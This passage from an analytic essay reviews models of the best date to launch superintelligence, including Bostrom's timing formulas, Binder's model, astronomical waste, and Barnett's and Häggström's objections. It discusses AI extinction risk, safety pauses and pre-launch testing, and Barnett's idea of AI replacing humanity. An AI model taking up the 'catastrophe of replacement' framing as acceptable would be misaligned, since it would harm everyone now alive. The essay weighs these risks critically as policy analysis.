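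These dollar values depend heavily on the value of a statistical life (VSL), which Scott and colleagues set at $11.5 million and Murphy and Topel set at $6.3 million. They also depend on how quickly ageing slows. An earlier study valued a slowdown that added 2.2 years of life at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. When Scott and colleagues bring their assumptions closer to that study's, they get $21 trillion for a similar gain. They attribute the remaining difference to the earlier study's assumption that ageing would slow gradually.

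### Healthy years and frail years

Extra years are worth less if people spend them in poor health. Scott and colleagues estimate what a 40-year-old American would pay for successive one-year gains of different kinds:

| What improves | First year gained | Tenth year gained | Thirtieth year gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life, with health declining as fast as now | $199,400 | $149,100 | $74,300 |
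| Length of life and health, through slower ageing | $333,900 | $286,300 | $189,600 |
| Years in good health, with the same length of life | $429,700 | $331,600 | Not possible |

The last row shows gains in healthy life expectancy, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. That measure can't rise by 30 years unless people also live longer.

In the authors' model, people enjoy both consumption and leisure more when they are in good health. Slower ageing improves both health and survival, and each makes the other more valuable. A medical advance that made old people healthier without lengthening their lives would not change mortality in Jones's model, even though many people might prefer it to extra years.

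Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) account for health by weighting each year by its quality. *The longevity dividend* uses this method to value longevity treatments. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, cite quality weights of 0.94 at age 20, 0.73 at 65 and 0.62 at 85, relative to a newborn. If the extra years in Jones's example counted 60% as much as other years, the cutoff for a γ of 2 would fall from 29% to about 21%.

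Longer life may well bring more years of illness. According to the title of Thapa, Najam and colleagues (2025), "Life-extending interventions do not necessarily result in compression of morbidity", meaning that illness does not necessarily take up a smaller part of life.

But people in poor health don't necessarily care less about staying alive. Murphy and Topel quote the EPA's science advisers, who knew of no published study showing that people with chronic illnesses would pay less than others to live longer. In Murphy and Topel's estimates, a year of life is worth more than $350,000 at about age 50 and less than half that by 80. The value falls because people plan to spend less at ages when they expect worse health. This doesn't mean that a lifelong disability makes someone's life less valuable.

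### Paying for longer lives

People in Jones's model get the extra years free, but AI might make longer life possible without making it cheap. A simple pill that slowed ageing would cost little, and people would spend nothing on longer life if no treatment worked. But if treatments worked and were expensive, people might spend a large part of their income on staying alive.

Hall and Jones expect richer people to choose to spend a larger share of their income on health, because an extra year of life brings another year of everything they enjoy. In most of their simulations, the best share of American GDP to spend on health exceeds 30% by 2050, and across all of them it ranges from 23% to 45%. The actual share was about 16% in 2007 and is now about 18%, so it has risen much more slowly than they thought desirable.

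Existing medicine also gives poor returns at older ages. Hall and Jones estimate that saving one more year of life in 2000 cost about $52,000 for people in their early forties, $125,000 for people in their early eighties and $379,000 for people in their early nineties. Even with the large spending increases they recommend, life expectancy would reach only about 81.5 years by 2050, though they suspect their estimates overstate how quickly returns fall. Spending more on today's medicine would not bring very long lives, so AI would have to find much better treatments.

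Even if the treatments that lower mortality were very expensive, Jones's planner would accept almost as much risk, because giving up consumption matters less when people are richer. With γ at 2, giving up half of today's average American consumption lowers the utility of a year from 6 to 5. At ten times today's consumption, giving up half lowers it only from 6.9 to 6.8. If treatments that halved mortality took half of everyone's consumption forever, the highest risk the planner would accept at 10% growth would fall only from 29.0% to 27.7%.

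Growth can therefore be valuable even when people have little use for more consumption, because it lets them pay for longer lives. Valuing AI's effects on income and health separately misses this.

Expensive treatments would still be hard for poorer people to afford. Under the same utility function, someone who consumes $20,000 a year would lose two-fifths of her utility if she gave up half her consumption. Ignoring discounting, she would need to live two-thirds longer to make up for the loss, while the average American would need to live only a fifth longer. Scott and colleagues warn that society will get the full value of slower ageing only if access is widespread. If the treatments remained this expensive, a year's delay would postpone longer life mainly for people in rich countries.

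## Life extension to centuries and the best launch date

In Jones's main example, AI doubles life expectancy. Bostrom considers a far larger gain, from 40 remaining years to 1,400, and works out the best date to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In his models, someone launches it on a single day, and it either kills everyone that day or immediately cuts everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom thinks the same trade-offs would hold if the AI arrived gradually.

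He considers only the length and quality of life of people who are alive now. He does not claim that this is the right moral view, and he advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. Without surgery, the patient has a small and growing chance of dying each day. Surgery might kill him at once, but success would bring many healthy years. He could also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some critics of AI development use, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence still die of something else. The surgery comparison has a moral weakness, since one patient's failed operation doesn't kill anyone else.

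The simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Launching gives people a longer life on average if the risk of extinction is below

1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If quality stays the same and people have 1,400 years left instead of 40, the cutoff is 97%. If AI added only 20 years, perhaps because it couldn't stop ageing, people would have 60 years left and the cutoff would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life also became twice as good, and to 93% if it became ten times as good.

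### The best date

In the timing model, safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year. Bostrom finds the launch date that gives people the most expected years of life:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here t* is the best wait in years, p₀ is the risk of extinction from launching today, and r is the rate at which that risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

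Suppose the risk today is 20% and falls by 10% a year. The death rate m₀ is 1/40, or 0.025, and m₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007:

t* = (1/0.105) × ln(0.0261/0.0243) ≈ 0.67 years

The best wait is about eight months, by which time the risk has fallen to 18.6%. The wait is short because the losses and gains from waiting nearly cancel out from the start. Safety research initially removes about two percentage points of risk a year. Over the same year, 2.5% of people die and lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about two points.

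The exact date therefore matters little. Launching today gives people 1,120 years on average, and waiting eight months adds less than one year. Waiting five years would give them 1,094 years, about 2% less than launching on the best date, but would cut the risk of extinction to 12%. Anyone who gave even modest weight to humanity's survival for its own sake would probably choose to wait five years.

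The risk at which launching becomes best doesn't depend on where the risk starts. If it starts at 50%, people should still wait until it reaches 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years. With that wait, their life expectancy is about 910 years, compared with 700 if they launch today. Anyone who repeated the calculation a year later would find that the risk had fallen and the remaining wait was a year shorter, so they wouldn't keep postponing the launch forever, as one reader worried they would.

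The longest waits come when safety improves slowly but steadily. With a starting risk of 95%, the best wait is about 17 years if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, 31 years at 1%, 15.5 years at 10% and two years at 90%. Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon finishes the job. (The table in Bostrom's paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31, a mistake that a reader found by rerunning the model.)

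### How much depends on the 1,400 years

Bostrom told readers that he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, and some of them thought it far too low for a world with superintelligence. The table shows what his formulas give for other figures, again assuming a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year and no change in quality of life.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Highest risk at which launching at once is best | Best wait from a 20% risk |
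|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 6% | 10.8 years |
| 120 years | 67% | 13% | 4.2 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 15% | 2.5 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 19% | 8 months |
| No limit | 100% | 19% | 5 months |

Assuming a lifespan much longer than 1,400 years hardly changes the best launch date, but assuming a much shorter one delays it. On Amodei's forecast that people might live to 150, someone aged 30 would have 120 years left, and the best wait would be about four years. If AI added only 20 years of life, the best wait would be almost 11 years. The case for launching within months therefore depends on AI largely overcoming ageing.

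In every row, the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never having AI is at least five times the risk at which people should stop waiting. With 1,400 years at stake and safety improving by 10% a year, a pause is worthwhile at any risk above about 19%.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

When Bostrom adds a discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait in the 20% example rises from eight months to 2.6 years. Discounting reduces the value of 1,400 years of life far more than the value of 40, so launching early offers a smaller gain but still risks almost as much.

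If a successful launch also makes each year of life twice as good, the best choice at the same discount rate is to launch at once. But better lives can shorten the wait only so far. With 3% discounting and safety improving by 10% a year, people should launch once the risk is below 15% if quality stays the same. The figure rises to 25% if life becomes twice as good and to 32% if it becomes ten times as good. It can never exceed

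(m₀ + discount rate)/(m₀ + discount rate + r) ≈ 34%

If life after AI is good enough, the value of present life hardly affects the choice of launch date. People then want the best chance of reaching the better life. While the risk is above 34%, another year of safety research gains more by improving that chance than it loses through that year's deaths and discounting.

Discounting can also bring the best date forward, because people who are impatient for a better life don't want to wait for it. Bostrom notes that the direction changes when the improvement in quality is large enough. His formula implies that the change comes at

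q₁/q₀ = 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, discounting favours an earlier launch once life after AI is about 1.23 times as good as life before it. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, life must be about 3.4 times as good. In Bostrom's tables for life becoming twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7 when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, but lengthens it from 22 years to 31 when the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year.

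Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even with $10,000 added to the prize. Bostrom allows for this by giving extra years less value the more of them a person has, using a γ of 0.26. Together with 3% discounting and a doubling of quality, this produces the following waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
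|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

The four-day wait comes from an oddity of the utility function. The function counts years from today, as if nobody had lived yet, so it gives enormous weight to the first few days before a possible catastrophe. This also inflates the waits in other cases, but less noticeably. In the main example, the best wait ranges from less than two months to 1.9 years as γ goes from 0.15 to 0.35, the range Bostrom takes from health economics.

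Even these more cautious planners accept large risks. If the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they wait 8.4 years and then launch with the risk at 20.6%.

### A death rate that is too high at first

Bostrom's timing formula uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, about three times the actual rate of 0.75%. The higher rate hardly matters when comparing AI with never having it, but it greatly changes how long it is best to wait, because the main harm of a delay is the deaths that occur during it.

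Bostrom doesn't try the lower rate of 0.75% in his formula. Using it raises the best wait from eight months to about 11 years, if the risk still starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. But a constant rate of 0.75% isn't right either, because it implies that people have 133 more years to live on average. Death rates rise as people age, so the share of today's population that dies each year will grow.

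A simple compromise is to start the annual death rate at 0.75% and raise it by a fixed amount each year, set so that people still have 40 years left on average. The best wait before launch is then about seven years.

| Death rate among people alive today | Dead after 1 year | Dead after 10 years | Dead after 40 years | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% every year | 2.5% | 22% | 63% | 8 months |
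| 0.75% every year | 0.75% | 7% | 26% | 11 years |
| Rising steadily from 0.75% | 0.8% | 10% | 55% | 7 years |

The true figure is closer to Bostrom's for a delay of 40 years and closer to the lower one for a delay of ten years or less. The real death rate probably also rises more slowly at first than in the last row. The UN expects 80 million deaths in 2040, at most about 1.1% of the people alive today who will still be living then, whereas the steady rise implies 1.6%. If the rise matched the UN figure, the best wait would be about nine years.

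The correction matters less when people discount the future, because impatience is then a larger part of the reason not to wait. With a 3% discount rate and a doubling of quality, lowering the death rate from 2.5% to 0.75% moves the best launch date from today to about 2.4 years from now. Bostrom's models all use a constant death rate before launch unless he changes it, so their shorter waits are probably too short.

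### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he doesn't define precisely, and a pause between having it and releasing it widely. He thinks the early part of the pause is the most valuable time for safety research. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to speed up their own work.

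In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years of the pause almost halve the risk, while five years of research before AGI, at 10% a year, would remove only about 41% of it.

Suppose AGI is five years away, and the risk would be 20% today but falls by 10% a year until then. The risk is about 12% when AGI arrives, and the best pause is 3.6 months. If the risk starts at 50% instead, the best pause is 1.3 years.

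These results depend heavily on how long Bostrom assumes rapid progress will last. Across the eight scenarios and seven starting risks in his main table, a pause is best in 44 cases, and in 32 of those it ends exactly when progress slows, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. If rapid progress lasted three years instead of a little over one, many of the best pauses would probably be longer. Bostrom has no data on how long rapid progress would last, because nobody has yet had such a system to study.

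Bostrom also lets the planner bring AGI forward. In the example with a 20% risk, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, instead of waiting five years for it and pausing for 3.6 months. He sums up getting AGI quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In this example, the launch comes four years sooner, at a risk of about 10% instead of 8%.

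The argument for haste depends on the model's assumptions that rushing to AGI doesn't make the initial system more dangerous and that the rapid safety progress is just as large whether researchers have had five years to prepare or none. If the later progress depends on the early work, going faster would reduce both. The argument also requires developers to pause once they have the system. Bostrom says that any company's lead over its competitors is now only a few months, so a company that paused for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead unless its rivals paused too.

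Bostrom considers three ways to pause. A leading developer could give up some of its lead, a government could impose a moratorium, or several countries could agree on one. He finds the developer's pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. Governments could make a pause last longer, but they might exempt military projects, drive the work into secret programmes or make the ban permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, which would make later progress more sudden and dangerous. For these reasons, he says his results don't support any particular policy on their own.

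### Testing during the pause

People might learn during the pause whether the system is safe. Bostrom models this by assuming the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. After each result, the planner updates the odds and either launches or keeps waiting.

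These tests can identify very dangerous systems, because those fail repeatedly, but they are poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one. Systems with those risks pass 90% and 80% of the time, respectively, so someone who starts out thinking the two risk levels equally likely would need to see six passes in a row before the lower one looked more than twice as likely as the higher.

Testing can make the best launch date earlier or later. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, because the planner can launch sooner if a system keeps passing. The average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 years to three and cuts the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. Testing improves expected utility in all eight scenarios, by at most about 3.6%. These figures assume that whoever controls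 the AI will act on a bad test result.

### If rejuvenation takes time

In Bostrom's models, the death rate falls on the day of launch. He expects treatments from AI short of AGI to need long clinical trials and more time to reach people worldwide, but he includes no such delay after a successful launch. Even Amodei, who is very optimistic, allows five to ten years for AI to make a century's worth of medical progress.

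Suppose the death rate stays at 2.5% a year for ten years after the launch and only then falls. Without discounting, a successful launch would give people about 1,100 years instead of 1,400. The best wait in the main example would rise only from eight months to nine, because the gain would still be so large that losing a fifth of it would hardly affect the decision.

The same ten-year lag has a much larger effect if people discount the future at 3%. If the quality of life stays the same, the best wait rises from 2.6 years to almost six. If life becomes twice as good at launch, launching at once is still best, so the case for launching early then depends more on immediate improvements in daily life than on longer lifespans.

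Some people might never get the treatments. One of Bostrom's readers pointed out that if only billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would barely change. Suppose instead that one person in ten lived that long and everyone else still had 40 years left. The average would be 176 years. Without discounting, if the risk started at 20%, the best wait before launch would be just under three years. Judged by the average, a risk of up to 77% would be worth taking rather than never having AI, even though nine people in ten would gain nothing from the launch and would be right to refuse it.

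### Longer lives without superintelligence

Anti-ageing medicine that arrived without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful, because more of today's people would survive until the AI was safe and the AI would add less benefit. If ordinary medical progress halved the death rate Bostrom assumes before launch, giving people 80 remaining years, the best wait in the main example would rise from eight months to 6.6 years.

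If people were confident that a breakthrough in life extension was coming, they could accept a longer delay even before it happened. Bostrom imagines them becoming confident that the rate of ageing will fall by 90% within five years. They could then postpone AI for 50 years with about the same risk of dying before it arrives as they would now face from a delay of less than ten years.

If medicine alone could give people 1,400 years of life, superintelligence would add nothing to their lifespans, so in the simplest timing model they would never have a reason to launch it. They might still want it for a better quality of life, which Bostrom's fuller models include. In one of his scenarios, where AGI is available now and the risk is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate falls low enough for 1,400-year lives, or to 14.9 if people also discount the future at 1.5% instead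 of 3%.

The death rate could also rise. Bostrom thinks AI close to AGI might help people make biological weapons, or might provoke a war, before it produces medicines that save many lives. He considers this more likely than a sudden fall in deaths. A higher death rate would favour a shorter pause, but the effect is modest unless the danger is extreme. In the same scenario with a 20% risk, doubling the death rate cuts the best pause from 1.3 years to between six and seven months.

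One reader objected that Bostrom gives no probability of medicine defeating ageing in the next 20 to 40 years without superintelligence. Bostrom tries different death rates but never combines them into a single estimate. This matters because even a moderate chance of such medicine would lengthen the best wait, especially for young people, who are much more likely than an 85-year-old to live long enough to benefit. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but notes that progress has been slow so far. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed it up, and sees this as another reason to pause late rather than now.

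Other readers suggested cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it worked and most people used it, fewer deaths during a delay would be final. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone has signed up, even after decades. Cryonics therefore does little at present to reduce the harm from delay for the world as a whole.

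### Binder's earlier model

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, also weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the danger of waiting, but it counts only the danger that humanity will go extinct from another cause before superintelligence can prevent it. Individual deaths don't matter in the model as long as humanity survives. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by a proportion equal to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

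Suppose this background risk is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Under Binder's rule, people should wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. If the background risk were 1% a year, they should wait about eight years and launch when the risk from AI is just under 9%.

Bostrom's simplest timing model puts the best launch date eight months away for the same AI risk. His rule and Binder's are almost the same mathematically, but Bostrom uses a 2.5% yearly chance that a person dies, while Binder uses the much smaller yearly chance that humanity dies out.

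## Whose gains and losses are counted

If only people now alive count, a year's delay that leads to 62 million deaths must lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to break even. A far smaller reduction could be enough if everyone who might ever live counts too, because extinction would then destroy much more. Bostrom counted future people in a 2003 paper and argued that safety matters vastly more than speed. In a 2026 paper he considered only people now alive and found that even high risks are often worth taking.

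### "Astronomical Waste"

*Astronomical waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with an apparent argument for haste. With very advanced technology, people could settle the reachable universe, which could support an enormous number of happy lives. Standard utilitarians want as much total happiness as possible, and they value a happy life equally whether it belongs to someone alive today or to someone who might never exist. For them, each year of delay in settling space means losing all the lives that people could have lived there that year.

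Bostrom nevertheless concludes that utilitarians should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny part of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk (the risk of permanently losing humanity's future) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The calculation is simple. Suppose the future would last T years and each year would be worth V. A delay of d years loses d × V. Lowering the risk of extinction by Δ saves Δ × T × V on average. The two are equal when

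Δ = d/T

If the future would last a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay, and a one-year delay has to lower the risk by only one in a billion to break even.

The break-even risk reduction doesn't depend on V, the value of each year. If the future would contain ten times as many people, a year's delay would lose ten times as much value, but extinction would also be ten times as bad. The huge number of possible lives is therefore no argument for haste. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now usually use the phrase to mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, rather than the loss from expanding late. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight can make a planner accept more risk, but only because the alternative in that model is never having AI.

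### How long the future would last

The one-in-a-billion figure assumes that humanity will be safe for a billion years once it has survived AI. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the future is astronomically valuable only if people are living through a "time of perils", after which the risk of extinction falls below 1% a century. Thorstad is unconvinced by two arguments for expecting such a fall: that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, and that risk rises as societies develop and then declines.

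If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% a century, humanity could expect to last only about 450 more years. A year would then be a noticeable part of the future, so losing it would matter much more.

AI might itself end the time of perils. Bostrom suggests in his 2026 paper that superintelligence could help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. If so, Binder's rule from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) applies. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a year's delay must lower AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however long the future would be.

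| Who counts, and what the future is like | Break-even risk reduction for a year's delay |
|---|---|
| People now alive, if AI would prevent nearly all deaths | 0.75 points |
| Everyone, with a 20% extinction risk every century | 0.2 points |
| Everyone, if AI would end a background risk of 0.1% a year | 0.1 points |
| Everyone, with a 1% extinction risk every century | 0.01 points |
| Everyone, if humanity is safe for a billion years | 0.0000001 points |

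Counting future people always lowers the figure here, by a factor of four in one case and by a factor of millions in another. Much of the difference comes from dangers unrelated to AI.

### Barnett's case for counting the living

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, would decide whether to delay AI by the effects on people alive today, and he expects AI to bring them much better medicine and higher incomes. He doubts that anyone knows what a delay would do over a billion years, since experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30. Hardly anyone would support a devastating war because of a calculation that it would benefit people over the next billion years, and he thinks delaying AI for the sake of the distant future is no easier to justify.

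Some distant effects may be easier to predict than others. Charlie Guthmann, who commented on the essay, imagines someone five million years ago trying to predict how the arrival of humans would affect chimpanzees. That person couldn't have foreseen the details, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and chimpanzees would become rarer. Extinction is also more predictable than most effects of a policy, because an extinct species doesn't come back.

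It is harder to know whether the future would be good. Guthmann points out that Bostrom's argument works only if future lives would be worth living on balance. Someone who thought the future equally likely to be wonderful or terrible would have no reason to give its loss much weight. But the doubt has to be almost total, because if there were even a one-in-a-thousand chance that surviving AI would secure a good billion-year future, and the other possibilities cancelled out, extinction would still mean losing the equivalent of a million good years. A person could refuse to let such a small chance decide the matter, but would then be rejecting the practice of weighing outcomes by their probability, not just long-range forecasts.

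Barnett's main objection is that AI differs from an asteroid, which might end the chance of any later civilization if it killed everyone. An AI that killed everyone would still exist, and might build its own civilization and spread through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but he doesn't think it would be an astronomical one.

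Whether he is right depends on how good the AI's civilization would be. Bostrom has warned of "a Disneyland without children", a world full of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious. Barnett replies that people have no good reason to think only biological brains can produce moral value. Guthmann worries instead that an AI that wiped everyone out would probably use the universe for things he considers much less valuable, and might even fill it with suffering.

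Replacing humanity's civilization with an AI one would be a small loss only if the two were almost equally valuable. If the AI's future were worth 90% as much as humanity's, losing the other 10% would be as bad as losing 100 million years out of a billion. Barnett could answer that nobody knows which future would be better. He also argues that a delay has to change the outcome permanently to matter much in the long run, because postponing an AI takeover would make little difference to the distant future.

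Having set that future aside, Barnett compares the lives that AI might end with the lives it might save. He argues that an AI able to kill everyone would also be able to cure ageing. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die during the wait. The UN's projections imply about 700 million deaths over the next ten years, but his conclusion still holds if AI would have prevented most of them. Both examples are easy to decide on his view, because the one-year delay cuts the risk by about 13 times the break-even rate of 0.75 points per year of delay, and the ten-year delay cuts it by less than a seventh of that rate.

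Barnett also doubts that a pause would lower the risk much. People made aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics safer by using them widely and correcting what went wrong, and he expects AI to become safer in the same way. The commenter titotal agrees that society adapts to technology as it spreads, but says this is harder when change is very fast. People can also learn from an accident only if some of them survive it, so the history of aircraft is weak evidence about a technology that might kill everyone at once.

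### The exchange rates people give

In an online debate, one participant who cares mostly about the long-term future said they would accept about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk to avoid a year's delay. Nearly all of this came from the chance that a war, a pandemic or some other shock during the delay would leave the world less able to handle AI. If deaths from ordinary causes were the only harm from waiting, the same person would accept only 0.002 points. Since about 0.7% of people die each year, the lower figure implies that an existential catastrophe is roughly 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

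People who count only present lives tend to accept an extinction risk closer to one percentage point in exchange for getting superintelligence a year sooner. A critic objected that anyone who followed this position consistently would probably cause human extinction within 100 years. A 1% risk taken every year does add up to a 63% chance of extinction over a century. But superintelligence has to arrive only once, and someone who accepts a 1% risk to get it a year sooner has no reason to take that risk again after it has cured ageing.

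The same critic estimated that people who ignore future generations should prefer a 50% risk of extinction now to a wait of more than about 35 years, because half of today's population would die during the wait. The estimate used figures from ChatGPT, in which 49% of people die within 30 years. The UN's projections imply at most about 29%, and that assumes everyone who dies in that time is already alive today. It would therefore take considerably longer than 35 years for half of today's population to die.

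The participants also disagreed about what most people would accept, and their guesses differed by a factor of about 100. One thought the answer was closer to 1 point than to 0.1, because societies spend far more on health care than on preventing human extinction. Another preferred 0.1, arguing that people care more about their children living full lives than about defeating ageing. This participant roughly halved the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, to allow for people's extra concern for their children. A lower guess was that no government would knowingly accept more than about 0.01 points, although governments have lived with a considerable risk of nuclear war.

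### Giving priority to the worse off

People alive now would benefit to different degrees from an early launch. Old and sick people may not survive a long wait, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. In Bostrom's timing model, if safety research cuts the risk of extinction by 10% a year, someone with a constant 10% chance of dying each year should want a launch once that risk falls below about 48%, while someone with a 1% chance should wait until it falls to about 8%.

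Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since it gives extra weight to the people whom waiting would hurt most. He considers the objection that poor countries have young populations, whose members have many years left. He replies that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

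That answer is doubtful. Bostrom estimates remaining life for the world as a whole by subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth. The same method gives about 44 years for a country with a life expectancy of 62 and a median age of 18, roughly typical of sub-Saharan Africa, and 38 years for one with a life expectancy of 82 and a median age of 44, as in much of western Europe. Poor people may still have more to gain from a richer world, but by this estimate they can wait longer for it because they have more years left to live.

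The effect of prioritarianism also depends on who counts as worse off. If people with few years left are worse off, the old get more weight and the best launch date is earlier. The date is later if the worse off are those who have lived the fewest years, because the young then get more weight. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think the ten-year-old has a stronger claim just from having lived fewer years.

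Bostrom prefers to compare whole lifespans, which gives these two equal claims. If life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising as it has recently, children there can expect longer lives in total than most people who are now old, so this measure also favours speed there. He is unsure about poor countries, where many children die in infancy.

### If seventy years fill the cup

The "full cup" view, that years beyond about 70 add little to a life, lowers the risk worth taking to get AI. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before she turns 70, and AI would guarantee her all 40. If later years were worth nothing and the alternative were never having AI, the highest risk of death she should accept would be 1 − 36/40, or 10%. Bostrom's figure for a 1,400-year life is 97%. If AI also made each year twice as good, the highest risk she should accept would rise to 55%, so the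 quality of life after AI would matter more than its length.

On this view, a launch threatens the young far more than the old, who have already had their full share of life. The young also count as worse off, because they might die before reaching 70. Bostrom rejects the view but concludes that accepting it would make the best launch date significantly later.

People can reject a limit of 70 and still think it worse for a child to die at five than for an adult to die at 80 instead of living to 130. In the online debate, one participant guessed that most people would say they care five to ten times as much about deaths among children and younger adults as about extending lives to 130. Giving early deaths that much weight would make a delay less harmful relative to extinction, since most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill all the children too.

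### Children and future generations

Many old people would want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom replies that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, who may need an early launch to survive, so he expects these concerns to roughly cancel out. This assumes that people would take equal risks for their older and younger relatives. A woman might love her mother as much as her son and still refuse to risk her son's life to give her mother another century.

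In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. Häggström also cares about later generations, a preference the calculation leaves out. He doubts that most people would risk death in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000, even if the risk were only 1%. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom also has none showing that people would accept the risks in his tables.

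Replying to similar criticism, Bostrom said that the person-affecting view may be part of a more complex moral view, or one group in a "moral parliament" where different theories share the decision, so its implications are worth knowing. He had also planned to analyse the timing from the impersonal view, but says he left that for future work that "might never get done". Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom distance himself from reckless conclusions while still publishing the calculations that support them. Häggström's objection is a fair warning about how people may use the paper, but it doesn't show that the calculations are wrong.

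### A few survivors

Bostrom's 97% cutoff seems even stranger when it is read as the share of people who die. He says in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die when superintelligence arrives. One reader imagined a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be the same as with a 97% chance that everyone died, yet almost everyone would consider the launch monstrous. Anyone who cared even slightly about future generations should prefer this launch to Bostrom's gamble, because the survivors could have children.

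The reader made the same objection to Bostrom's timing models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the simplest model is when the risk reaches 32%. Measured by the average number of years lived, launching then is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity to benefit the rest.

Bostrom answered that the 97% figure concerns only whether a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He added that deliberately killing some people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery that killed most people would also leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives, and some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone faced the same odds.

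The appeal to inequality does separate the two cases, since nobody survives at anyone else's expense if everyone dies. The appeal to allowing progress is less persuasive for the people who launch the AI. They would knowingly take a 32% chance of killing everyone, which is much closer to imposing a risk than to standing aside.

### Consent

Häggström also complains that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Surgery is normally acceptable only if the patient agrees, and nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority. He would call it paternalism if supporters of an early launch said that people were confused about what they really wanted.

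A majority vote could lead to a later launch than Bostrom's averages suggest. People who would soon die without AI weigh heavily in those averages, but each would have only one vote. Most people are not old or seriously ill, and many of them could wait some years at little risk to themselves.

Barnett starts instead from a presumption of liberty. He points out that enforcing caution across a whole society usually requires coercion, which also needs a justification. People who would die during a pause may not have agreed to it, just as others haven't agreed to a launch. But voters could end a pause if they changed their minds, whereas a launch that killed everyone would be irreversible.

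## How much of the benefit a slowdown postpones

Most of the break-even figures so far assume that a year's pause in AI development makes every benefit a year late. The pass-through shows how far that is true:

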